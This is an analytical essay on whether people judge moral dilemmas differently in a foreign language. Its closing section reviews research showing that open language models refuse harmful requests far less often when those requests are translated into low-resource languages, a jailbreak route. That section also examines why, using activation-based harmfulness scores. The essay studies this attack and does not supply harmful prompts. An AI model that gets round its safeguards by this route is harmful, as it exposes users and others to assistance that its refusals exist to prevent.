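*Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023) combined process dissociation with measures of proficiency and comprehension. The researchers recruited 353 students at two Russian institutions and randomly assigned them to read ten pairs of dilemmas in Russian or English. A hundred students did not finish and they excluded 16 others, leaving 132 in the Russian group and 105 in the English group. On average, the students had started English at age 7 and studied it for 12 years.

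The students rated their own English and answered 50 questions from a standard test of grammar and vocabulary, scoring 34 on average. Those in the English group also rated how well they had understood each dilemma, from 1 (nothing at all) to 10 (everything).

In the incongruent dilemmas, students accepted the harm 42% of the time in Russian and 50% of the time in English (*p* = .033). D was 0.35 standard deviations lower in English (*p* = .008), while U differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between the two languages (*p* = .77). The rise in utilitarian choices therefore came from weaker concern about causing harm, with no sign of stronger concern about outcomes.

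Among students reading in English, those who reported understanding more scored higher on both concern for outcomes (U; *b* = 0.31, *p* = .002) and concern for rules (D; *b* = 0.27, *p* = .011). Kirova and colleagues suggest that the foreign language may affect moral judgment indirectly, by making the dilemmas harder to understand fully. People can hardly feel strongly about a harm or benefit whose scale they have not grasped.

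If that is right, weaker understanding causes at least part of the moral shift, and a rough calculation shows how large that part could be. The English group rated its comprehension at 9.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.09. Suppose the Russian group understood everything and would have rated its comprehension at 10, about 0.9 standard deviations higher. Suppose also that the coefficients are causal and give the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in comprehension. Incomplete understanding would then lower D by about 0.24 standard deviations, roughly two thirds of the actual fall.

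By the same calculation, U should have fallen by about 0.27, but it did not fall. The margin of error on the observed difference just excludes a fall of that size. The mismatch is only borderline once the uncertainty in the coefficient is included, but it is a reason to doubt that comprehension explains most of the result. If poor understanding did lower D by that much, something else must have kept U from falling.

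Self-reported comprehension is also weak evidence about cause. Students who skim the dilemmas may report understanding less and answer more erratically, which lowers U and usually D. This could happen just as easily in Russian, but the Russian group gave no comprehension ratings. Each student's ratings were also very consistent across dilemmas, with an internal reliability of .97. This implies a correlation of about 0.6 or more between ratings of any two dilemmas, so the ratings may reflect general confidence in English more than understanding of a particular story.

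Requiring a minimum level of comprehension is not enough to rule out an influence of comprehension on the moral answers. Everyone in the final English group gave an average comprehension rating of at least 5.25, and most reported understanding nearly everything, yet differences within that narrow range were still associated with differences in moral answers. Readers also can't report details they missed without noticing, so detecting those would require factual questions, such as what the bombs would do.

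The exclusions probably hid some of the effect of poor understanding. Kirova and colleagues removed 11 people with very low test scores. All 11 seem to have come from the English group, because the 44 intermediate and 61 advanced scorers who remained add up to its 105 members. This removed the weakest readers from only one group, as the exclusions in Costa and colleagues' first experiment may also have done.

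The results for proficiency were less clear than those for comprehension. Students with lower test scores had a lower U in English than in Russian, while those with higher scores had about the same U in both. D showed no significant pattern of this kind. Kirova and colleagues infer that poor English weakens concern about outcomes, while concern about harm is weaker in a foreign language regardless of proficiency. The data are too imprecise to support that contrast, since the coefficients are 0.40 for U and 0.20 for D, each with a standard error of 0.18, and chance could easily produce the difference.

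### What other decompositions found

Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking more or feeling less?*, ran six experiments with almost 1,300 native speakers of German, English or Spanish. Concern for rules (D) was lower in the foreign language in all six, and concern for outcomes (U) was reliably lower in three. Muda, Niszczota, Białek and Conway (2018) found both lower. Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski (2019) found the same in 634 Polish students using the CNI model, with no change in the general preference for inaction.

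Peressotti and colleagues tested 310 Italians who knew English and 298 who spoke Venetian, the regional language of north-eastern Italy. Concern for rules (D) fell in both English and Venetian, while the falls in concern for outcomes (U) were not significant.

| Study | Concern about causing harm | Concern about outcomes | Utilitarian choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayakawa and colleagues | Lower in all six experiments | Lower in three | No reliable change |
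| Muda and colleagues | Lower | Lower | No reliable change |
| Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski | Lower | Lower | No reliable change |
| Kirova and colleagues | Lower | No reliable change | 42% to 50% |
| Peressotti and colleagues | Lower | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The fall in concern about causing harm is the most consistent result. Utilitarian choices rose in only one of the five studies, which fits the null results other researchers found with large mixed sets of dilemmas. Peressotti and colleagues suggest that mixing congruent and incongruent dilemmas may dampen the rise, because people judge a dilemma differently depending on what they read alongside it.

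It is less certain that concern about harm (D) falls further than concern about outcomes (U). In the study by Peressotti and colleagues, D fell from 0.739 in Italian to 0.690 in English, and U fell from 0.365 to 0.337. D fell more in absolute terms, but proportionally D fell by 7% and U by 8%. For Venetian, both fell by about 8%. A non-significant fall in U is therefore poor evidence that a foreign language affects only concern about harm.

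Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, propose that a foreign language weakens concern about harm and concern about outcomes by the same proportion. In their illustration, which uses invented numbers, concern about harm in a dilemma like the footbridge might start at 10 and concern about outcomes at 8. If both lose 25%, they drop to 7.5 and 6, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5 and a few more people choose to push. In a dilemma like the switch, both might start at 8 and drop to 6, which leaves the balance unchanged.

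This explains how choices can become more utilitarian without anyone caring more about outcomes. But in the example the two concerns are equally strong in the switch dilemma, whereas 81% of the students Costa and colleagues tested would pull the lever. If concern about outcomes starts out stronger, weakening both by the same proportion should make people less willing to pull it.

On the logistic scale, shrinking the difference between the two concerns by 25% would raise the footbridge rate from 18% to about 24% and lower the switch rate from 81% to about 75%. Shrinking it enough to raise the footbridge rate to the 44% that Costa and colleagues reported would lower the switch rate to about 56%, as widespread guessing would, but they reported a switch rate of 80%. Proportional weakening could therefore explain a small footbridge effect, but not one as large as theirs.

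If poor comprehension caused the weakening, less proficient readers should score lower on both U and D. In two of the three experiments where Hayakawa and colleagues found a lower U, U fell more among people whose foreign language was further behind their native one, but D was unrelated to proficiency. Peressotti and colleagues instead found that D rose with proficiency test scores, while U was unrelated to them. Different measures of proficiency may explain part of the disagreement, since Hayakawa and colleagues used self-ratings and Peressotti and colleagues used short tests, with ten questions for English and eight for Venetian.

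### More deliberation or weaker emotion

Some researchers have suggested that the effort of reading a foreign language slows people down and makes them weigh outcomes more carefully. If so, U should be higher in a foreign language, but none of the five studies found that. Evidence of more careful thinking is also inconsistent. Hayakawa and colleagues gave a longer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test in two experiments. Foreign-language readers solved more puzzles than native-language readers in one experiment (1.97 against 1.61 out of four) and fewer in the other (2.25 against 3.08 out of five).

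Deliberation would not explain the fall in D either. Gawronski and Ng pooled studies of reflective thinking and found that it is associated with slightly more sensitivity to outcomes (*r* = .08) and to moral rules (*r* = .12). More reflective readers should therefore have shown more concern about breaking a rule against harm.

Weaker emotion fits the fall in D better, because the dual-process account attributes the refusal to push to an emotional aversion. In the two experiments where Hayakawa and colleagues measured empathy with a questionnaire, more empathic people had higher D scores, and foreign-language readers reported slightly less empathy. Empathy, enjoyment of thinking and scores on the reasoning puzzles together accounted for 26% of the fall in D in one experiment and 40% in the other. Empathy's share was about 12% and 18% of the fall, respectively. These figures are uncertain because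 the differences in empathy between the language groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, measured emotion more directly. In their second study, 152 Chinese students read the footbridge dilemma and a version of the switch dilemma in Chinese or English. After each dilemma, they rated on a 7-point scale how upset, worried and sad it made them. Average distress was 5.38 in Chinese and 4.88 in English, and the drop was about the same for both dilemmas. Approval of the harm rose only for the footbridge dilemma, from 9.7% in Chinese to 22.2% in English.

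Distress also did not explain the footbridge shift. Students reading in English rated the push about 1.4 points more permissible on a 7-point scale, but the part of this difference explained by distress was close to zero, with a confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.11. If weaker emotion caused the shift, it was a kind of emotion that these ratings did not measure.

The emotional explanation concerns aversion to pushing the man, but the students could have been upset about the five workmen, the man on the bridge or having to choose. They reported more distress over the switch (5.30) than over the push (4.96), so the ratings probably did not capture aversion to pushing. They also gave the ratings after making their judgment, and judging may have changed how they felt.

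Effort and emotion may also interact. *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care* describes an experiment in which Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn measured how much people sweated, a sign of arousal, while rating selfish and ethical statements. Using a foreign language raised arousal overall but reduced the difference in response between the two kinds of statement. The researchers suggest that the stress of using the language may mask the emotional signals that normally guide judgment. If so, processing difficulty would weaken moral judgment even in a reader who understood every word.

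The Venetian results are hard to explain by emotion alone. Venetian lowered D about as much as English did, although Miozzo and colleagues had found that regional languages evoke as much emotion as Italian.

### Less access to moral rules

Geipel and colleagues propose that a foreign language makes moral and social rules harder to recall because people learn many of them in childhood, as prohibitions in their native language. This would explain why only the footbridge judgments change, since there are familiar rules against pushing people off bridges but none against flipping switches. The proposal also fits a fall in D without a fall in U.

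Geipel and colleagues offered this proposal to explain their results, including those of a third study, which tested whether the effect is confined to personal dilemmas. They gave about 70 native German speakers four moral dilemmas in German or English. One involved keeping the cash from a rich person's lost wallet, which breaks a rule but involves no physical force and serves no greater good. In another, a parent must smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of villagers.

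| Judgment | German (1–7) | English (1–7) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 1.53 | 2.04 | 0.51 |
| Keeping the money | 1.90 | 2.42 | 0.52 |
| Smothering the baby | 2.18 | 2.63 | 0.45 |
| Switching the trolley | 3.67 | 3.87 | 0.20 |
| Everyday choices with no moral issue | 4.50 | 4.87 | 0.37 |

The rises for the push and the wallet were significant, and the other three were not. Geipel and colleagues take the wallet result as support for their proposal, and explain the null result for the baby by noting that the baby would die in any case. But the rise for the baby was nearly as large as the rise for the wallet, and the differences between the four moral dilemmas were well within what chance could produce. Ratings of everyday choices, such as making two car trips to protect the upholstery, also rose, by 0.37 points, and this rise narrowly missed significance (*p* = .062).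 English readers may have given higher ratings to everything, so this study offers little support for an explanation specific to moral rules.

In the earlier studies, Geipel and colleagues used one of the everyday questions, about taking a train or a bus, to check comprehension. Among the Chinese students, 93.5% chose the train when asked in Chinese and 94.4% when asked in English. This makes widespread guessing unlikely, but it does not rule out that students misread the footbridge story.

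They also report that people with lower proficiency were more willing to approve the push (*r* = −.22 in their first study and −.21 in their second). But they gave everyone in the native-language group the highest possible proficiency score. The difference in approval between the two language groups would therefore have produced a negative correlation even if proficiency made no difference among foreign-language readers.

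D fell in Venetian even though 73% of the Venetian speakers had learned the language before the age of 5 and many still spoke it with their families. This counts against the version of the idea in which people mainly recall rules in the language their parents used. Peressotti and colleagues suggest that public settings such as schools, the media and civic institutions also shape people's moral views, and these settings use Italian rather than Venetian or English. This explanation fits their results, but they did not measure how easily people recalled any rule.

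Poor comprehension could also be an explanation. Less proficient Venetian speakers had lower D scores, and the researchers did not ask them how well they understood the recordings.

### Reasons that are hard to put into words

Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable*, argues that a foreign language limits the reasons people can express. Saying that one person died so that five could live takes little more than arithmetic. It takes more vocabulary and effort to explain why killing someone is worse than letting someone die, or why one person's death cannot simply be offset against the benefit to others. People who struggle with the language can still make the argument about numbers, so they choose the option they can justify most easily, even though they don't care more about outcomes.

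Two findings from people using their native language point in different directions. Gawronski and Ng describe three studies in which British participants became more sensitive to moral rules when asked to think about reasons for their choices. Their sensitivity to outcomes did not reliably change. If reasons support rule-following, losing access to them could well lower D, the measure of concern for rules.

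Dias Costa relies instead on a study by Rokosz and colleagues (2025), in which groups were more sensitive to outcomes than individuals were, but no more sensitive to rules. Dias Costa concludes from this that arguments about outcomes are easier to state. But if more discussion strengthens concern for outcomes, a language that restricts discussion should weaken concern for outcomes rather than concern for rules.

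The argument is theoretical, and Dias Costa reports no new data. The dilemma studies do not test it, because their participants mostly pressed yes or no and never had to explain themselves. Dias Costa therefore proposes scoring the reasons people give, using a five-item scheme, and makes four predictions that nobody has yet tested:

- Among people who make the same choice, those who find the foreign language harder will give thinner reasons, with less reference to duties and rights.
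- Better self-reported reading in the language will reduce this loss.
- The loss will be greater in dilemmas that involve direct physical force.
- An unrelated mental load will thin out people's reasons in their native language too.

For the prediction about reading proficiency, Dias Costa cites Stankovic and colleagues' finding that the shift in choices shrinks as reading ability rises. Kirova and colleagues describe the same finding as the opposite, with the shift growing. Whichever description is correct, a shift in choices does not measure the reasons for them.

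A test would have to separate reasoning from writing, because people who write in a weak foreign language will produce shorter and simpler explanations of almost anything. Researchers could have them read the dilemma in the foreign language and explain their choice in their native one. If the explanations were still shorter and simpler, the loss would have occurred before the writing began, either in the readers' reasoning or in their understanding of the story. Researchers would then need to ask factual questions about the dilemma to tell which.

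## Hard-to-read print, time pressure and mental load

A foreign language makes a dilemma harder to read, but it may also stir less feeling or make childhood rules harder to recall, and any of these could shift people's choices. Researchers can test difficulty separately by presenting the dilemma in people's native language and printing it in faint type, setting a deadline, or giving readers something to memorise while they decide. If difficulty alone causes the moral foreign-language effect, these changes should also increase utilitarian choices.

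### One account, two predictions

Psychologists who use the dual-process account expect opposite results depending on how they make the task harder. Cognitive load, the demand that a second task places on attention and memory, should leave less capacity for weighing outcomes, and a tight deadline should leave less time for it. Both should therefore make utilitarian choices rarer.

Hard-to-read print is supposed to have the opposite effect. It causes disfluency, the feeling that a text is hard to process. Readers may take that feeling as a sign that the problem itself is hard and think more carefully, which should make utilitarian choices more common.

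A foreign language feels difficult and uses mental capacity, so the account can explain a rise in utilitarian choices by the feeling of difficulty and a fall by the mental load. Experiments on hard-to-read print and on mental load test these two explanations separately.

### Dilemmas in faint print

*Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas* (Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues, 2018) tested 51 students at the University of Granada. The students read two stories, one about a crying baby and one about a burning building, each in a personal and an impersonal version. They rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the victim, from 1 (definitely no) to 6 (definitely yes). In these stories, unlike in the footbridge dilemma, the victim would have died anyway and the reader's own life was at stake.

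The hard-to-read text was in pale grey italics. Each student read one block of dilemmas in easy print and another in hard print, and about half started with each. Students rated the sacrifice 3.29 on average in hard print and 3.01 in easy print (*p* = .02), but the whole difference came from those who saw the hard print first.

| Order | Students | Easy print | Hard print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard print first | 26 | 3.06 | 3.61 |
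| Easy print first | 25 | 2.96 | 2.96 |

Three of the four averages are close to 3, and the exception is the hard print in the first block. Because order could have distorted the comparison, Spears and colleagues also analysed the first block alone, when each student had seen only one kind of print. The difference was 0.65 points, with a margin of error from about 0 to 1.3. In the second block, the hard print scored slightly lower (2.96 against 3.06).

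It is hard to see why careful thought would raise the ratings only in the first block. Novelty is a poor explanation, because every student had already read a practice question in hard print. Students who began with easy print may have stuck to their first answers, since the second block contained other versions of the same two stories, but this doesn't explain why the average fell by half a point among those who began with hard print. Chance is a serious possibility with 51 people.

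The result also differs from the foreign-language effect, which Zhu and colleagues found mainly in personal dilemmas. Hard print raised first-block ratings by 0.55 points for the personal dilemmas and 0.76 for the impersonal ones. The difference between these increases could easily be due to chance, so a larger effect on personal dilemmas remains possible, but the study provides no evidence of one.

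There is also little evidence that the print made reading harder. Students did not spend reliably longer on it, and their mood was no worse afterwards. Spears and colleagues asked four questions about the stories, such as where the people hiding with the baby were found, but report no scores. The students answered these questions after reading both blocks, so the scores would have reflected memory as well as understanding.

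Guessing probably doesn't explain the result. It would pull the average answer on the 1-to-6 scale toward 3.5, but the average for the impersonal dilemmas rose past that, from 3.20 to 3.96. The margin of error is wide, however, and guessing could account for most of the rise for the personal dilemmas, from 2.72 to 3.27.

Other research on print and moral judgment is no more consistent. Spears and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Laham, Alter and Goodwin, in which people judged offences such as eating the family's dead dog less wrong when the descriptions were easy to read. One explanation is that easy reading is pleasant and the feeling carries over to the act described. If so, hard print should make a sacrifice look worse and utilitarian choices less common.

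Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022), in *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, note that Nadarevic and Kroneisen failed to repeat that result. In three experiments, Grolleau and colleagues found the opposite effect for corporate misconduct. Only people high in moral relativism, the tendency to judge by circumstances rather than fixed principles, judged the misconduct less unethical when the report was harder to read.

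### Does hard print make people think harder?

Spears and colleagues' explanation depends on an earlier claim that hard-to-read fonts improve reasoning. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, the same three puzzles that Costa and colleagues used. Students who read the test in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 puzzles on average, compared with 1.90 for those given a normal font.

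*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. People solved an average of 1.43 puzzles in normal fonts and 1.42 in hard-to-read ones. The confidence interval for the effect of hard-to-read fonts runs from 0.06 fewer puzzles to 0.05 more, so it excludes even a tenth of the original improvement of 0.55. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit.

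Meyer and colleagues also found a likely reason for the original result. The whole difference came from one puzzle about machines making widgets. In the hard font, 16 of 20 students solved it, compared with 4 of 20 in the normal font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the original normal-font group had solved it, the result would have been far from significant (*p* = .36).

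Defenders of the original claim suggested that hard-to-read fonts help only people who are able to benefit from further thought. Meyer and colleagues tested this in several ways and found no support for it. For example, they gave some people hints that the tempting answers were wrong and looked at the 2,145 who could then solve all three puzzles. Before the hints, these people had averaged 2.46 correct answers in normal fonts and 2.45 in hard-to-read ones.

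Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, from 50 seconds to 53 in the four studies that measured time, but people may have spent the extra seconds reading the words. People who misread a puzzle usually get it wrong, so the equal scores also suggest that these fonts did little damage to understanding. Hard fonts are therefore a weak substitute for a foreign language, which nearly doubled the time people spent reconsidering their answers in Hu and colleagues' first study.

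Without an effect of hard-to-read print on reasoning, Spears and colleagues' result lacks its main explanation. The same evidence makes it less likely that Costa and colleagues' foreign-language readers did better on the puzzles because reading felt difficult.

### Memory tasks and deadlines

In the best-known load experiment, Joshua Greene and colleagues in 2008 had 82 people search for digits while judging dilemmas. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* recounts that the load did not change the judgments. The load slowed utilitarian judgments by about 0.75 seconds but did not slow deontological ones, which Greene and colleagues took as a sign that utilitarian judgments need more deliberate thought. Bostyn lists two studies, with 311 and 85 people, that failed to replicate the slowing.

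Some later experiments found fewer utilitarian judgments under load, but others found more. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, people under high load made more utilitarian choices than people under low load when the dilemma called for action, but load made no difference when the dilemma called for inaction. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, time pressure has reduced utilitarian judgments in some studies, increased them in others and had no effect in still others. In at least one study, the result depended on whether killing one person would save five or 500.

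With results this scattered, individual experiments settle little. A meta-analysis of 44 articles combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. It covered four ways of encouraging or hindering careful thought:

- Cognitive load, such as remembering a pattern of dots while judging.
- Tiring people beforehand, for instance with a demanding task, stress or lack of sleep.
- Prompting people to reflect or to answer by instinct, through instructions or a task such as the Cognitive Reflection Test.
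- Time limits and enforced delays.

On average, judgments were 0.06 standard deviations more utilitarian when people could think carefully (95% CI 0.00 to 0.12), which is the direction the dual-process account predicts. The effect narrowly missed significance (*p* = .057), and none of the four methods had a significant average effect on its own. The average was only 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas, where the account predicts the clearest effect.

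Small studies with results against the account were largely missing from the published literature, which suggests publication bias. One standard correction adds the results that seem to be missing, so that small studies fall evenly on both sides of the average. It added 17 results and moved the estimate to −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. A second correction, which tends to overcorrect, gave −0.11, a significant effect in the direction opposite to the one the account predicts.

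However, in studies that confirmed their manipulation had worked, the average was 0.11 and just significant, so ineffective manipulations may have diluted the overall figure. But this average did not differ significantly from the average for the other studies.

### Why two reviews can disagree about significance

*Intuitive deontology?* (2025), a larger meta-analysis of 731 effects from 139 studies, reports a small but significant tendency for intuition to favour deontological judgments (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26).

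To compare this with the other review, we can divide the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by π/√3 (about 1.81), which gives an approximate difference in standard deviations. The last column below shows what each estimate would mean if 20% of people made the utilitarian choice when free to think and the whole effect came from hindering thought.

| Meta-analysis | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Utilitarian choices when thought is hindered |
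|---|---|---|---|
| 68 studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 | 18.3% |
| 139 studies | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 | 17.5% |

Each estimate lies inside the other's interval, and the two differ by less than one percentage point in the last column. The larger review reaches significance mainly because its interval is narrower, and a narrow interval can exclude zero even when the effect is tiny. The two reviews also draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

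An experiment would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small (0.06 standard deviations) between two groups. The average study in the smaller review had about 195. So most of the conflicting results on load and deadlines could be noise around an effect close to zero, although the results vary more than sampling error alone would produce.

Even if the small effect is real, it is in the wrong direction to explain the foreign-language result. On average, the language studies found somewhat more utilitarian choices in a foreign language. If a foreign language only added mental load, the rate of those choices should fall by a point or two. So something else about a foreign language must cause any rise, such as weaker feeling or missed details. A memory task doesn't test well for missed details, because the words remain familiar.

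The smaller meta-analysis also covers only verdicts on whether an act is wrong, permissible, appropriate or acceptable, and excludes even answers to questions such as "Would you push the button?" It therefore provides no evidence about how well people reason. People under load could reason much worse and still reach the same verdict, perhaps because they made up their minds before they began reasoning.

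Twelve of its studies did use process dissociation, which gives some indication of why people reached their verdicts. The measure of concern about outcomes (U) was 0.11 standard deviations lower when people were less able to think carefully, but the interval, from −0.01 to 0.23, includes zero. A fall in U would be ambiguous anyway, because guessing and misreading also lower it.

### Reasons under load

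Moral dumbfounding is defending a moral judgment without reasons to support it. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a preregistered study of 1,686 people, reports that people under cognitive load were less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but that their judgments did not change.

*Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, reports four smaller experiments that used this kind of task. People read about a brother and sister who have sex without harming anyone, rated how wrong it was, and then read arguments against the usual objections. They then chose one of three answers: nothing was wrong, it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. Anyone who picked the last answer had to type the reason.

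| Experiment | People | Chose to give a reason, no load or low load | Chose to give a reason, under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 100 | 51% | 47% |
| 3 | 129 | 67% | 53% |
| 4 | 127 | 65% | 55% |

The share fell in all four experiments, though the overall pattern of answers differed significantly only in the first and third. In the second, the comparison group also had to memorise a pattern of dots, though an easier one, and this may have reduced the contrast. In the third and fourth, McHugh and colleagues excluded people who did badly on the memory task. This removed less attentive people only from the load group, so the groups were no longer fully comparable.

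Load made no detectable difference to people's first ratings in any experiment. But people gave those ratings before the counter-arguments, and their verdicts were less stable afterwards. In the first experiment, 45% of people under load ended up saying that nothing was wrong, compared with 15% of the others. This did not recur in the second or third experiment. In the third, load instead tripled the share who called the act wrong but had no reason, from 8% to 25%. The much larger preregistered study supports this second pattern, in which people keep their verdict but have no reason for it.

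So people's reasons can get worse even when their verdicts don't, at least in this kind of task. This is close to Dias Costa's prediction that mental load will make people's reasons thinner even in their native language. The task tests that prediction only partly, because it records whether people have a reason, not how much the reason refers to duties or rights. The story is also unusual because the obvious reasons, such as harm, don't apply.

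The difference between reasons and verdicts may also be exaggerated. Most people immediately call incest wrong, but finding a reason that holds up against the counter-arguments is hard. As Chapman and Chapman warned, a general loss of ability would show up more clearly on the harder task. People trying to remember a pattern may also have avoided the only answer that required typing.

### Whether readers still understood

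Most of this research did not establish whether people understood the dilemmas equally well with and without the added difficulty. In the 68-study meta-analysis, about half of the effects came from studies that checked whether their manipulation had worked. The listed checks compare things like response times, memory scores, heart rates and reported effort, but none tests understanding of the dilemma. This is a particular problem for deadlines, because a rushed reader may not take in the whole story. Poor comprehension could then change verdicts, or go unnoticed if verdicts stay the same.

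McHugh and colleagues did test comprehension in their fourth experiment, with three questions about a separate passage. The load group scored no worse than the control group, and they concluded that the memory task had probably not been demanding enough. The scores don't measure how well people understood the story about the siblings, which they had read earlier. People also memorised a new pattern just before each main question, so the load probably affected answering more than reading. To compare the loss of reasons with any loss of understanding, the experiment would have needed people to read the story itself under load and then answer factual questions about it.

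## Refusals in 23 languages by three open models

Language models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) and *All Languages Matter* (2023) were the first to report weaker refusals in low-resource languages. *All Languages Matter* found more unsafe answers outside English in all four models it tested. Neither paper explained why the models behaved this way.

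Aziz and colleagues looked for the reason in three open models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, using Google Translate to translate the requests from English. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, and seven medium-resource languages each make up between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages, each below 0.1%, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

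### How far refusals fell

| Model | Harmful refused, high | Harmful refused, medium | Harmful refused, low | Harmless refused, high | Harmless refused, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 1.1% | 9.8% |

From the high tier to the low tier, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 24 percentage points in Gemma, 51 in Llama and 57 in Qwen. In Swahili, Gemma still refused 86.2% of harmful requests and only 1.0% of harmless ones. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one.

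Aziz and colleagues call the failure selective because the models still answered most harmless requests. But refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1.1% to 9.8%. On the logistic scale, this rise (about 2.3 units) is roughly as large as the fall in refusals of harmful requests (2.2 units). The models made more errors of both kinds, whereas greater willingness to answer would, on its own, have reduced refusals of harmless requests too. Either they had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or they sometimes declined because they could not follow the request. Yoruba contributes a good deal to the rise, but the average without it is still 6.5%.

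Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply was a refusal. It agreed with human readers on 92.5% of 600 replies in low-resource languages. Most of its mistakes were counting other replies as refusals, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower.

The smaller drop in refusals from the high to the medium tier depends heavily on the judge. PolyGuard, a multilingual moderation tool, covers four of the medium-resource languages. GPT-4o-mini put Llama's refusal rate at 83.5% in the high tier and 67.1% in those four languages, while PolyGuard put it at 95.4% and 90.6%. The drop in the low tier depends less on the judge. A third judge, Qwen3Guard, covers four of the low-resource languages, and its average refusal rates for harmful requests there were within 4 points of GPT-4o-mini's for every model. However, it counted more refusals of harmless requests, with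 an average of 21% for Qwen compared with GPT-4o-mini's 9%.

The fall to 43.9% means that the models refused less often, but it does not measure how much more help they gave with harmful requests, because GPT-4o-mini had instructions to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. Such replies can be common. When Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4, 30% of its replies to harmful requests in Zulu and 67% in Hmong were nonsensical or otherwise neither harmful nor a refusal.

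### A score for harmfulness

Aziz and colleagues examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as it processes text, to tell whether a model failed to recognise harm or recognised it but failed to act on it. At one middle layer, they separately averaged the activations for harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages. A request's harmfulness score is its position along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.

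They then scored requests in the other languages on the same scale. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. In the rest, the rate was lower but still well above the 50% expected by chance. The rate was also high in several languages where the model refused few harmful requests.

However, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Altering the activations along this direction also changed how often the models refused, which is evidence that the direction causally affects refusal.

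A model can refuse much less often while its scores still separate the two kinds of request. As an invented example, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the model refuses any request that scores above 1.

| | High-resource language | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless requests | −1 | −1 |
| Average score, harmful requests | 2 | 0.85 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 2% |
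| Harmful requests refused | 84% | 44% |
| Chance that a harmful request outscores a harmless one | 98% | 90% |

On the logistic scale, the refusal rate for harmful requests and the ranking figure fall by nearly the same amount, about 1.9 and 1.8 units. The refusal rate drops by 40 points and the ranking figure by only 8 because the ranking figure started close to its ceiling. Both fall because harmful requests stand out less.

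In this example, the model has therefore lost some of its ability to recognise harm, and because its threshold is fixed, it fails to refuse many harmful requests. In a pure failure to act, the model would refuse less often even though its scores stayed the same. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 would raise refusals of harmful requests to 80%, but it would also raise refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 16%. A new threshold could fully restore the original performance only if the harmless scores had dropped by the same amount as the harmful ones.

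Aziz and colleagues have become more cautious about this. In the first version of their paper, posted in May 2026, they wrote that the score separated low-resource requests "nearly as well as high-resource ones". In the revised version, they conclude only that a complete absence of information about harmfulness cannot explain many of the failures. This claim is weaker than the one in the paper's title, and the evidence supports it better.

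### Do the models understand the requests well enough?

The main rival explanation is that outside English the models often fail to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which weakens the signal to refuse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for it in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which studied the same three models in 14 languages. Their evidence is a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 when they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models, but German and Yoruba do not fit the explanation well.

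| Model | Separation, German | Separation, Yoruba | Harmful answered, German | Harmful answered, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 56.6% |

In Llama and Qwen, the silhouette score for harmful and harmless requests was higher in Yoruba than in German, yet the models answered far more harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests are tightly clustered, which raises the score even though the two groups are poorly separated. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of how well a model separates the groups.

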